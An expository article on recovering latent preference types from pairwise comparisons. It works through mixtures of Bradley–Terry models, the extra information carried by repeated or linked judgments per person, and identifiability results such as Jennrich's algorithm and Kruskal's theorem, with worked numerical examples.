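# Recovering latent preference types from several judgments per person

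## Preference types and judgments linked to one person

Researchers often study preferences through pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. Psychologists and economists have long collected such data, and developers of language models now train their systems on people's choices between two candidate responses. Part of the disagreement between people is stable. For example, one reader reliably prefers short summaries, while another prefers long ones. Researchers commonly describe such a population by dividing it into a few preference types. A preference type is an unobserved class of people who share the same answer probabilities, and a type's share is its proportion of the population. The analyst has to infer the types from the answers alone.

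A judgment here is one person's answer to one pairwise question. If the dataset records which judgments came from the same person, a handful per person can determine the preference types, under conditions that mathematicians have worked out. Without that record, even a far larger number of judgments is usually not enough.

### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

The standard model of a single type gives each item i a positive weight w_i and sets the probability that item i beats item j at w_i/(w_i + w_j). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. These probabilities depend only on the ratios of the weights, so the analyst fixes the scale by convention, for instance by setting one weight to 1.

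In a mixture of r types, type a has share q_a and puts its own weight w_i^(a) on item i. The model first draws a person's type with probabilities q_1, …, q_r, and each of that person's answers then follows that type's Bradley–Terry probabilities. Economists call this family of models mixed multinomial logit. The multinomial logit also covers menus of three or more items, where the probability of choosing an item is its weight divided by the menu's total weight. With two items, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

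Code a judgment as +1 if the person prefers the first option and −1 if the person prefers the second. When question k compares item i with item j, the mean answer of type a is

P_ka = (w_i^(a) − w_j^(a)) / (w_i^(a) + w_j^(a)),

a number between −1 and +1. The list of these means, one for each question, is the type's answer profile. A person of type a gives answer x_k with probability (1 + x_k P_ka)/2, and the joint probability of one person's m answers is

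Pr(x_1, …, x_m) = Σ_a q_a Π_k (1 + x_k P_ka)/2.

Suppose readers compare a short summary (A), a medium one (B) and a long one (C) of the same article. Sixty percent of readers like brevity, and their weights for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1. The other forty percent like detail, and their weights are 1, 2 and 4.

| Question | Mean answer, brevity type | Mean answer, detail type | Mean answer, whole population |
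| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/15 |
| B or C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/15 |
| A or C | 3/5 | −3/5 | 3/25 |

The product in the joint probability expresses conditional independence, meaning that once a person's type is known, one of their answers gives no further information about the others. Across the population, however, the answers depend on each other. A reader picks A over B with probability 0.533 and B over C with the same probability, so if the answers were independent, a reader would make both choices 28.4 percent of the time. The formula gives 31.1 percent because a reader who picks A over B is more likely to be of the brevity type, and so more likely to pick B over C.

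Conditional independence is a debatable assumption about people. Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, adopt it. They add that it would effectively hold even if each person first formed a complete ranking and read the answers off it, provided the pairs are distinct. This is true when no item appears in two pairs, but it can fail otherwise. Someone who ranks three equally weighted items A, B and C at random puts A above B and B above C with probability 1/6, whereas independence would give 1/4. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, warn against treating one person's comparisons as independent when they come from a ranking.

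### Linked and anonymous judgments

Linked judgments are known to come from the same person, for instance because the dataset includes annotator identifiers. Judgments without such a link are anonymous. Linking establishes that all the answers in a group reflect the same preference type, but it does not identify that type.

Anonymous data give only a separate tally for each question. With enough data, the analyst learns the population's mean answer to each question, Σ_a q_a P_ka, and nothing else. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies this aggregate probability of preferring one response to another as the information that comparison data encode, whatever process generated the answers. Linked judgments add joint frequencies, which show how often the same person gives a particular combination of answers. For several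 different questions, the average across people of the product of each person's answers equals the sum over types of each type's share times the product of its profile entries for those questions. This average is called a moment. The second moment uses two linked judgments per person and the third uses three, so anonymous data supply only the first.

The literature uses similar names for two kinds of data that are easy to confuse. Each of Oh and Shah's observations consists of several comparisons answered by one person. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study mixtures in which two recorded comparisons may come from people of different types. They point out that Oh and Shah's method needs comparisons grouped by person, even with infinite data.

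### When the data determine the types

Even an analyst who surveyed infinitely many people, and so knew the exact distribution of the answers, could not recover the types and their shares if a different set would produce the same distribution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, call a model strictly identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. No mixture of types meets this definition literally, because swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" doesn't change the distribution, and r types can be labelled in r! ways. Statisticians therefore ask only for identifiability up to relabelling, which Allman and colleagues still count as a form of strict identifiability.

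Even this requirement is often too strong. If two types have the same answer profile, no data can determine how their combined share is split between them. Generic identifiability allows for such exceptions by requiring the parameters to be identifiable except on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the parameter space, like a line on a plane.

Statisticians had used mixtures of independent yes/no answers for decades, for example to classify bacteria, although they knew that the parameters were not identifiable even up to relabelling. Allman and colleagues resolved this puzzle with the weaker definition, showing that with enough questions per individual, identifiability fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero. Their proof uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables.

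Identifiability is a property of the exact distribution and does not determine how large a sample is needed. An analyst cannot consistently estimate parameters that are not identifiable, and even identifiable parameters may require an enormous sample, especially when the true population is close to one of the exceptional cases.

### Types, shares and individual people

"Finding the types" can mean recovering the types themselves (their answer profiles and the weights behind them), estimating the share of people in each type, or assigning a given person to a type. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

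By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person belongs to type a is q_a times the probability of that person's answers under type a, divided by the sum of that product over all types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, compute this in every round of their fitting procedure. In the summaries example, suppose the analyst knows both types and both shares exactly. A reader who picks A over B is of the brevity type with probability 0.75. If the reader also picks B over C, the probability rises to 0.857, and if they then pick A over C, it rises to 0.96. But if a reader picks A over B and then C over B, the probability returns to its starting value of 0.6. Four readers in nine give a pair of answers that cancels in this way. Only more answers from the same reader can reduce the uncertainty about that reader's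 type, so surveying more people would not help.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) illustrates the same gap with a record of whether each of a million people had the flu in each of five years. Five yes/no entries give a poor estimate of one person's risk, but the whole record can show quite accurately how risk varies across the population. The paper also gives an extreme case, in which many coins are each flipped twice and the four possible outcomes turn up equally often. Almost every coin must then be nearly fair, because biased coins would land the same way twice more than half the time. This is true even though two flips reveal almost nothing about any single coin. The problem goes back at least to the psychometrician Frederic Lord's work on test scores in the 1960s, which is the starting point for *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations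 of Parameters* (2019).

Chidambaram and colleagues note that a person who answers enough sufficiently varied comparisons reveals their own preferences without a population model. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features in the model of the person's preferences, so this is impractical for models with many features.

Shares are the easiest quantity to estimate once the types are known. If an earlier study had established the two profiles in the table, anonymous answers to "A or B" would be enough to determine the shares. The population mean is (2q − 1)/3, where q is the share of the brevity type, so a mean of 1/15 gives q = 0.6. Usually, researchers have to learn the profiles and shares together from the same answers, which is harder.

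### What one judgment per person leaves open

Suppose each person answers one question and the answers split 50/50. Everyone may be indifferent and pick at random, or the population may consist of two equal camps, each certain of its answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers cannot distinguish these two populations, since both produce the same 50/50 distribution. Uneven splits are ambiguous in the same way. A 70/30 result fits both a single type whose members all choose the first option with probability 0.7 and two camps of 70 and 30 percent, each certain of its answer.

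One might hope that many different questions, each put to different people, would settle the matter. Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that they need not. Describe each option by a list of features and each person by a preference vector β, which says how much the person values each feature. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(β·d), where d is the difference between the two options' features and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Let half the people have preference vector β and the other half −β. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the population chooses the first option with probability

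½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½,

whatever the options are. The vector β has dropped out. It could be short or long and could point anywhere. It could also be zero, in which case everyone is indifferent. The readers of summaries are already an opposed pair of this kind. With shares of 60 and 40 percent, a faint trace of their preferences survives in the last column of the table. Move the shares to 50 and 50 and the whole column becomes zero.

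Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated the problem. They assigned each person one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites with shares of 30 percent each, and collected one pairwise choice per person. The opposed pair adds a constant 0.3 to every choice probability, so the probabilities vary only with the third personality's preferences. A mixture fitted to these choices predicted the opposed personalities' preferences with 51.5 and 55.0 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the third's with 65.1 percent. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0, 77.3 and 71.0 percent. These models also had plenty of data, so the missing links between judgments by the same person do not explain the whole gap. As a remedy, Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking for a choice among three options.

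Preference types can be hidden even when the population does not look indifferent, as it does when its halves hold exactly opposite preferences. Oh and Shah describe two populations that rank four items a, b, c and d. In the first, half the people hold a > b > c > d and the other half b > a > d > c. In the second, half hold b > a > c > d and the other half a > b > d > c. Everyone in both populations puts a and b above c and d, and both populations split evenly on a against b and on c against d. Their tallies match for every pair of items and for rankings of any three. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first population and d to c in the second, so asking the same person both questions would reveal the difference.

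Restricting the model can sometimes make types identifiable from one comparison per person. This is impossible if answer profiles may take any values, because a single type whose profile equals the population means always fits. The Bradley–Terry form excludes many profiles, and Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons, even with unknown shares. Counting equations makes the number five plausible: five items give ten pairwise probabilities against nine unknowns (four free weights for each type and one share), while four items give six against seven. The exceptions include opposed types with equal shares, and Zhao and Xia had already shown that strict identifiability fails. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only two types, and Fang and colleagues list much of the wider problem as open.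 However, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, recovered up to four components from simulated comparisons but did worse with five. All of these results depend on the Bradley–Terry form being correct within each type. If it is not, an analyst with anonymous data can mistake the misfit for a second type.

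## What two judgments from the same person reveal

For each pair of questions, linking two judgments per person adds one number to the population means: the second moment, or average product of the two answers. Because a person's answers are independent once the type is given, it equals a weighted sum over the types:

E[x_k x_l] = Σ_a q_a P_ka P_la.

Write μ_k for the population's mean answer to question k. Subtracting μ_k μ_l from both sides gives

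Cov(x_k, x_l) = Σ_a q_a P_ka P_la − μ_k μ_l.

The right-hand side is the covariance of the types' mean answers, weighted by each type's share. Noise within a person drops out because, under conditional independence, it is uncorrelated between the two answers. In the summaries example, the answers to "A or B" and "B or C" have covariance 1/9 − 1/225, or 0.107. The share of readers who pick both A over B and B over C is higher by a quarter of this, or 2.7 percentage points, than it would be if the two answers were independent.

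### Persistent disagreement

If the same person answers the same question twice, the covariance becomes

τ_k = Σ_a q_a P_ka² − μ_k²,

the variance between types of the mean answer. This is the persistent disagreement on question k. It is zero if all types have the same mean answer, and it reaches its maximum, 1 − μ_k², if nobody ever changes their answer. Since 1 − μ_k² is also the variance of a single answer, τ_k divides that variance into a stable part and noise within people. For "A or B" the stable part is 0.107 out of 0.996, and for "A or C" it is 0.346 out of 0.986.

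Disagreement rates also give τ_k. For two answers x and y, each +1 or −1, (1 − xy)/2 is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so its mean is the probability that they differ. For two people chosen at random, the mean of xy is μ_k², so they disagree with probability (1 − μ_k²)/2. For one person asked twice, the mean is μ_k² + τ_k, so the two answers differ with probability (1 − μ_k² − τ_k)/2. The first rate exceeds the second by τ_k/2. Two readers of summaries disagree on "A or C" 49.3 percent of the time, and one reader asked twice gives different answers 32 percent of the time. Doubling the gap recovers τ_k = 0.346.

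All this assumes that the second answer is a fresh one. A person who remembers the first answer and repeats it will inflate τ_k.

Few datasets allow the calculation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice. One small exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot responses that draw on a user's personal history. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one response much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The scale also allowed ties, so some of the other 24 cases may be ties rather than reversals. These figures estimate how often people contradict themselves, but calculating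 τ also requires the rate at which different people disagree on the same question, and the study can't supply it because participants judged responses to their own queries.

A large τ can come from people interpreting the rating criterion differently rather than holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two annotators, one who reads "helpful" as informative and another who reads it as emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, so their difference would count as persistent disagreement.

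### People with no preference

A forced choice can also hide the lack of any preference. Saravanan and colleagues let a person's underlying answer be +1, 0 or −1, where 0 covers ties, refusals and options the person cannot compare. They assume that someone forced to choose turns a 0 into a fair coin flip. Let α be the proportion of zeros in the population. For a single question, anonymous forced choices reveal μ, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that the remaining possibilities are exactly

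0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The bounds hold because a person who answers 0 with probability a has a mean answer at most 1 − a from zero. Every point inside the bounds is possible. In a population with only one type, τ is zero, and in one where each person always repeats one of the three answers, τ is as large as it can be. Mixing the two populations in different proportions produces every value in between. A 70/30 split has μ = 0.4, which is compatible with any α from 0 to 0.6 and, if α is 0, with any τ from 0 to 0.84. If the best action differs between two populations in this region, any rule based on anonymous answers will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

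Repeated questions determine τ, and an option to abstain determines α. Three populations that all split 50/50 when forced to choose show why neither can replace the other:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | Abstain if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone leans each way equally often | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps, each certain | 50% | 0% | 0% |
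| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated judgments limit α to at most 1 − μ² − τ. If μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.6, at most 24 percent of answers can be coin flips. A single "abstain" button gives only the combined total of ties and incomparable options.

Assuming that undecided people answer as if flipping a fair coin makes the analysis easier. Suppose they instead tend to click the first option, so that their forced answers average c rather than zero. Saravanan and colleagues show that the observed mean is then μ + cα, and an analyst can no longer recover even μ from anonymous answers. If 20 percent of answers are really zeros and all of them go to the first option, evenly balanced preferences produce a mean of 0.2. This tendency also distorts τ when some types are undecided more often than others. Researchers can make forced answers behave like fair coin flips again by randomizing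 the option order separately for each repeat and coding answers by option instead of position.

### Sample sizes and a synthetic test

To estimate τ, Saravanan and colleagues average the products of the repeated answers and subtract the square of the anonymous mean. With n_R repeated pairs and n_B anonymous answers to a question, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most

2 exp(−n_R ε²/8) + 2 exp(−n_B ε²/32).

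About 3,500 pairs and 14,000 anonymous answers are enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. With an abstention option, estimating α equally well takes only about 185 answers, because the analyst observes abstentions directly. These are worst-case bounds. The standard error of the average product is at most 1/√n_R, so 400 pairs are enough to bring it down to 0.05. The estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/n_B on average, but a simple correction removes this bias.

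Saravanan and colleagues' evidence for the method is entirely synthetic. They simulated 360 questions in three equal groups. In the first group, τ and α were both 0.02, and the right action was to average out the disagreement as noise. In the second, τ was 0.35, and the right action was to personalize. In the third, α was 0.35, and the right action was to ask further. All three groups had the same set of population means, so anonymous answers could not distinguish them. Each question received 512 anonymous answers, between 2 and 64 repeated pairs, and an equal number of answers with an abstention option. The decision rule checked whether the estimates of τ and α exceeded 0.15.

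Only the rule that used both repeats and abstentions reliably recovered all three actions. Part of this result follows from the design. The anonymous baseline always averaged, so it scored exactly one third. The rules with only repeats or only abstentions could each choose between just two of the three actions, so they could score at most two thirds. The simulation also used far less data than the bound requires, which is about 20,000 repeated pairs per question to guarantee getting all 360 questions right with 95 percent probability. With 64 pairs, the standard error of the average product can be as high as 0.125, about the same as the distance from 0.02 to the threshold. The simulated people satisfied conditional independence by construction, so the test is weak evidence of how well repeats would work with real annotators.

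### Why two judgments do not recover the types

Knowing how much the types differ is not enough to know what they are. The answer profiles form a matrix P, with a row for each question and a column for each type. The averages E[x_k x_l] form the matrix P·diag(q)·Pᵀ, where diag(q) has the types' shares on its diagonal. Repeated questions supply the entries with k = l. Adding a row of ones to the bottom of P makes the product include the population means too. B is this larger matrix with each column multiplied by the square root of its type's share. Two judgments per person reveal only BBᵀ.

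Let R be any rotation, meaning a matrix with RRᵀ = I. Then

(BR)(BR)ᵀ = BRRᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ,

so BR fits the data exactly as well as B. Squaring the last row of BR gives a new set of shares, and dividing the other rows by the last row gives new profiles. If every entry of the original profiles lies strictly between −1 and +1, a small enough rotation keeps the new ones within those limits too. Allman and colleagues credit Kruskal with the general observation that two-way tables have no unique decomposition once there are two or more types.

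If each person answers two different questions once, the analyst also lacks the diagonal of the matrix, and still more populations fit. All three populations below produce the same table of answers to questions 1 and 2:

| Population | Shares | Profile of type 1 | Profile of type 2 | τ, question 1 | τ, question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.6, 0.4 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, −0.4) | 0.470 | 0.240 |
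| II | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.84, 0.76) | (−0.36, −0.36) | 0.360 | 0.314 |
| III | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.926, 0.690) | (−0.446, −0.290) | 0.470 | 0.240 |

Both populations have means of 0.24 and 0.20. The average product is also the same, at 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.384 in population I and 0.5 × 0.6384 + 0.5 × 0.1296 = 0.384 in population II. The two means and the average product determine the whole table: 45.6 percent of people choose the first option both times, 23.6 percent choose the second both times, and the rest give one of the two mixed pairs (16.4 and 14.4 percent). Which population is the right one still matters for individuals, because someone who chooses the first option both times is of type 1 with probability 0.95 in population I but 0.89 in population II.

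Repeating question 1 would separate population I from population II, because their values of τ differ, but not from population III, which is a rotation of population I. Even with the means, the covariance and both values of τ known exactly, the share of type 1 could be anything from about 0.45 to 0.77. Adding more questions while still collecting two judgments per person can narrow this range, but cannot reduce it to a single value if no type is certain to give any particular answer.

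In these populations, people who choose the first option on question 1 have a mean answer of 0.471 on question 2, and everyone else has a mean of −0.242. Each group is a blend of the two types, so one type's mean on question 2 must be at least 0.471 and the other's at most −0.242. Any pair of means that meets these conditions will fit the two-answer table, such as 0.6 and −0.4, 0.76 and −0.36, or +1 and −1. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) proves more generally that if the observed blends are not all the same and one of them lies strictly inside the region spanned by the true components, there are infinitely many decompositions.

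### When two judgments are enough

Pairs of judgments do determine the types if the types' answer distributions are so extreme that the analyst can't replace them with more extreme ones. The precise condition, called joint irreducibility, is that any weighted sum of these distributions that is itself a probability distribution has no negative weights. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) prove in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* that, under this condition, two independent judgments from each person determine the types' answer distributions and their shares, so no other mixture fits, even one with more types.

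For pairwise preferences, the condition is very demanding. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out that when there are finitely many possible answers, it amounts to separability. This means each type must sometimes give an answer that no other type ever gives. With one repeated question, that allows at most two types, one always choosing the first option and the other always choosing the second. Nobody would then contradict themselves, but the returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to confirm their earlier choice about a third of the time.

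Drawing both questions at random from a long list relaxes the requirement somewhat, because each type can then have its own distinguishing question. Suppose the types are vegetarians and meat eaters choosing between dishes. Vegetarians never pick steak over salad, so picking steak identifies a meat eater. But the analyst also needs a choice that some vegetarians make and no meat eater does, which is much harder to find. Even one mistaken click by a meat eater would violate this condition. Bradley–Terry types can never satisfy it, because their positive weights give every answer a positive probability.

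Continuous responses are more promising, because jointly irreducible types can then overlap completely. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres are jointly irreducible, because the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit in one tail and falls towards zero in the other. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) gives an estimator for such paired observations and applies it to particles striking adjacent detectors and to words from the same tweet. The preference equivalent would be a finely graded rating of how much better one option is. However, a slider with 101 positions is still discrete, so each type would again need a position that no other type ever uses.

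## Kruskal's theorem and why three judgments can identify the types

Two judgments per person give an analyst three numbers: two means and a covariance. A model with two types has five unknowns: four mean answers and one share. A third question adds two unknowns, for a total of seven, but it also adds a mean, two covariances and a third moment, so the analyst has seven numbers too. Matching counts do not guarantee a unique solution, but for two types one can solve the equations by hand.

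### Two types and three questions

Take population I, in which 60 percent of people have mean answers of 0.8 and 0.6 and the other 40 percent have −0.6 and −0.4. Add a third question on which the types' means are 0.4 and −0.2. The population means are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16, and the covariances are

C12 = 0.336, C13 = 0.2016, C23 = 0.144.

The third central moment, the average of (x_1 − μ_1)(x_2 − μ_2)(x_3 − μ_3), is −0.04032. These seven numbers determine the frequencies of all eight combinations of answers, so nothing else in the data could help identify the types.

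Write d_k for the gap between the two types' mean answers to question k. Type 1's mean lies q_2 d_k above the population mean, and type 2's lies q_1 d_k below it. Therefore

C_kl = q_1 q_2 d_k d_l,

and the third central moment equals q_1 q_2 (q_2 − q_1) d_1 d_2 d_3.

Dividing one covariance into the product of the other two cancels the gaps on questions 2 and 3:

C12·C13/C23 = q_1 q_2 d_1² = 0.4704.

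This is τ_1, the persistent disagreement on question 1. Answers to three different questions are therefore enough to determine how much the types disagree on each one, even if nobody answers the same question twice.

The shares come from the third moment. Dividing it by the square root of C12·C13·C23 removes all three gaps:

−0.04032/0.09876 = (q_2 − q_1)/√(q_1 q_2) = −0.408.

If s is this ratio, then q_1 − q_2 = −s/√(4 + s²) = 0.2. Since the shares sum to one, they are 0.6 and 0.4. Then d_1² = 0.4704/0.24 = 1.96, so the gap between the types on question 1 is 1.4. Their means are 0.24 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.8 and 0.24 − 0.6 × 1.4 = −0.6. The same steps give the types' means on the other two questions.

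Taking the positive square root amounts to calling the type with the higher means "type 1". If two of the covariances are negative, reversing the order of the options on the question they share makes all three positive. The product of the three covariances cannot be negative with two types, so a clearly negative product in the data rules out a two-type model.

The third question rules out populations II and III, which matched population I on two questions. Population II would need a gap of 0.672 on question 3 to reproduce C13, but a gap of 0.514 to reproduce C23. Population III, with means of 0.454 and −0.134 on question 3, matches all three means, all three covariances and the values of τ. It differs from population I only in its third central moment, which is zero instead of −0.04032 because its shares are equal.

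Three judgments can identify the types even when two equal and opposed camps make every population mean zero. When readers of summaries are split evenly between the two types, the covariances are 1/9, 1/5 and 1/5. The third moment is zero, so the shares are equal, and C12·C13/C23 = 1/9, so the two types' mean answers to "A or B" are 1/3 and −1/3.

### The joint distribution as a tensor

For more types, it helps to write the problem with matrices. Let M_1 have one row for each type and one column for each possible answer to question 1, and let its entries be the probabilities of those answers. In the example, the rows of M_1 are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Define M_2 and M_3 in the same way for the other questions. Then

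Pr(x_1, x_2, x_3) = Σ_a q_a M_1(a, x_1) M_2(a, x_2) M_3(a, x_3).

The left-hand side is a tensor, here a 2 × 2 × 2 array of frequencies. Each term on the right is a rank-one tensor, meaning that every entry is a product of one number for each index. Because judgments are independent given the type, one type produces a rank-one tensor, and a population of r types produces a sum of r of them. Finding the types means splitting the observed tensor into these rank-one pieces. If only one split exists, the types are identifiable.

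### Jennrich's argument

There is a short proof of uniqueness when questions 1 and 2 each have r possible answers and M_1 and M_2 are invertible. Let T be the table of joint frequencies for questions 1 and 2. Let T₊ be the same table, but counting only people who also choose the first option on question 3. In the worked example they are:

| Answers to questions 1 and 2 | T: everyone | T₊: also first option on question 3 |
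| --- | --- | --- |
| first, first | 0.456 | 0.312 |
| first, second | 0.164 | 0.098 |
| second, first | 0.144 | 0.072 |
| second, second | 0.236 | 0.098 |

Let Q be the diagonal matrix of shares and D the diagonal matrix of the types' probabilities of choosing the first option on question 3. Then

T = M_1ᵀ Q M_2 and T₊ = M_1ᵀ D Q M_2.

Multiplying T₊ by the inverse of T eliminates both the shares and question 2:

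T₊T⁻¹ = M_1ᵀ D (M_1ᵀ)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is an eigenvalue decomposition. The eigenvalues are the types' probabilities on question 3, and the eigenvectors are their answer distributions on question 1. In the example, T₊T⁻¹ has rows (0.709, −0.077) and (0.034, 0.391). Its eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). Multiplying T on the left by the inverse of M_1ᵀ gives QM_2. Each row of QM_2 sums to that type's share, and dividing each row by its sum gives M_2.

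If another population of r types produced the same T, its matrices would also be invertible, because T has rank r, and the same calculation would apply to it. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to scale, so the other population must be the original one with its types relabelled.

The calculation also shows what happens to the rotations that two judgments allow. Replacing M_1ᵀ with M_1ᵀR and QM_2 with R⁻¹QM_2, where R is a rotation or any other invertible matrix, leaves T unchanged but turns T₊ into

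(M_1ᵀR)(R⁻¹DR)(R⁻¹QM_2).

The new matrices can describe types only if R⁻¹DR is diagonal, because each type must have its own probability on question 3. If the entries of D all differ, R⁻¹DR is diagonal only when R reorders and rescales the types.

The argument also works when questions have more possible answers than there are types. In *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, Vijayaraghavan (2020) replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, and T and T₊ with two random weighted sums of slices. A slice is the table of answers to questions 1 and 2 for one particular answer to question 3. With random weights, the eigenvalues are distinct unless two types have identical answer distributions on question 3, so two types can give one answer equally often as long as they differ on another.

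Researchers usually call this procedure Jennrich's algorithm. Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, points out that the name is historically wrong. In 1970, Harshman published a slightly less general version of the uniqueness theorem and an algorithm, crediting both to Jennrich, but that algorithm did not use simultaneous diagonalization.

An analyst can check the main condition without knowing the types. Allman and colleagues show that the joint distribution of two answers has rank r, the number of types, exactly when the types' answer distributions are linearly independent on both questions. With exact frequencies, the analyst could check the condition by computing this rank. For two types and yes/no questions, this means checking that the covariance between the two answers is not zero.

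### Kruskal's theorem

Jennrich's argument demands a lot of questions 1 and 2 and very little of question 3. Kruskal proved in 1977 that the three questions can share the burden more evenly. His theorem uses a stricter notion of rank. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. Suppose a question has a "no preference" option and three types answer it as follows:

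| Type | First option | Second option | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Any two of these rows are independent, but type 3's row is the average of the other two, so the Kruskal rank is 2. If type 3 answered exactly like type 1, the ordinary rank would still be 2, but the Kruskal rank would fall to 1 because two rows would be identical.

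Let I_1, I_2 and I_3 be the Kruskal ranks of M_1, M_2 and M_3. Kruskal's theorem states that if

I_1 + I_2 + I_3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then no other set of r or fewer rank-one tensors has the same sum. The matrices are unique except for the order of their rows and their scale, since doubling a row of M_1 and halving the matching row of M_2 changes nothing. For answer probabilities, even this freedom disappears. Every row has to sum to one, and the factor left over is the type's share. As Allman and colleagues stress, the argument takes r as known. A population with more than r types might still fit the same data.

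The matrix for a yes/no question has only two columns, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. The ranks for three such questions therefore sum to at most 6, which is enough for only two types. The sum reaches 6 only if the two types differ on every question.

Jennrich's argument applies when two of the Kruskal ranks equal r and the third is at least 2. Kruskal's condition is more flexible. For four types, the three ranks must sum to at least 10, which questions with four, three and three possible answers can satisfy. Jennrich's argument would need two questions with at least four answers each. With three questions of ten possible answers each, Jennrich's argument works for up to ten types, while Kruskal's theorem works for up to fourteen.

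Kruskal developed the theorem for models of unobserved classes in psychology, and his proof was notoriously hard to follow. Rhodes (2009), in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*, derives the theorem from the diagonalization argument. He multiplies the tensor by matrices that send some types' rows to zero. Once enough types are removed, the remaining rows are linearly independent in two of the three directions, and diagonalization applies to them. He then recovers the full set of types by induction on r.

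The bound 2r + 2 cannot be lowered in general, because Derksen found tensors whose Kruskal ranks sum to 2r + 1 and whose decomposition is not unique, as *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Lovitz and Petrov, 2021) notes. But many tensors that fail Kruskal's condition still have a unique decomposition. The same paper gives a weaker condition that uses ordinary ranks. For three questions, it requires that for every group of s ≥ 2 types, the ranks of the three matrices restricted to that group sum to at least 2s + 2.

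The difference matters when some types resemble each other on part of a questionnaire. Suppose there are four types and three pairs of yes/no questions, with each pair treated as one question with four possible answers. On the first pair, types 1, 2 and 3 differ on only one of the two questions, so their three rows are linearly dependent. The same is true of types 1, 2 and 4 on the second pair. On the third pair, all four rows are independent. The Kruskal ranks are at most 2, 2 and 4, so their sum is at most 8, short of the required 10. But if any two types differ on every pair, and each of the first two pairs also separates the remaining type from the dependent three, the Lovitz–Petrov condition holds and the types are identifiable.

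The Lovitz–Petrov condition is also easier to check, because one can verify it in polynomial time. Computing Kruskal ranks is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. For decades nobody had an efficient way to find the decomposition that Kruskal's theorem guarantees, and researchers offered a $100 prize for settling whether one existed. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, answered the question with a randomized algorithm that works under either condition. The algorithm assumes an exact tensor, which no finite survey provides.

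### Grouping yes/no questions into blocks

Three yes/no questions are enough to identify only two types. To identify more, Allman and colleagues sort a person's judgments into three blocks and treat each block as one answer. A block of b judgments has 2^b possible values. For a given type, each entry in a block's matrix is the product of that type's probabilities for the individual answers. Kruskal's theorem then applies to the three blocks as it does to three questions.

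The best arrangement for yes/no questions is to form two blocks of ⌈log2 r⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up, and leave one question on its own. Each large block then has at least r possible values, so it can have Kruskal rank r. The single question has Kruskal rank 2 if all the types answer it differently. The total is exactly 2r + 2, which leads to the theorem that r types are generically identifiable if each person answers

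m ≥ 2⌈log2 r⌉ + 1

different questions.

| Types | Questions | Sizes of the blocks | Sum of the Kruskal ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 |
| 5 to 8 | 7 | 3, 3, 1 | r + r + 2 = 2r + 2 |

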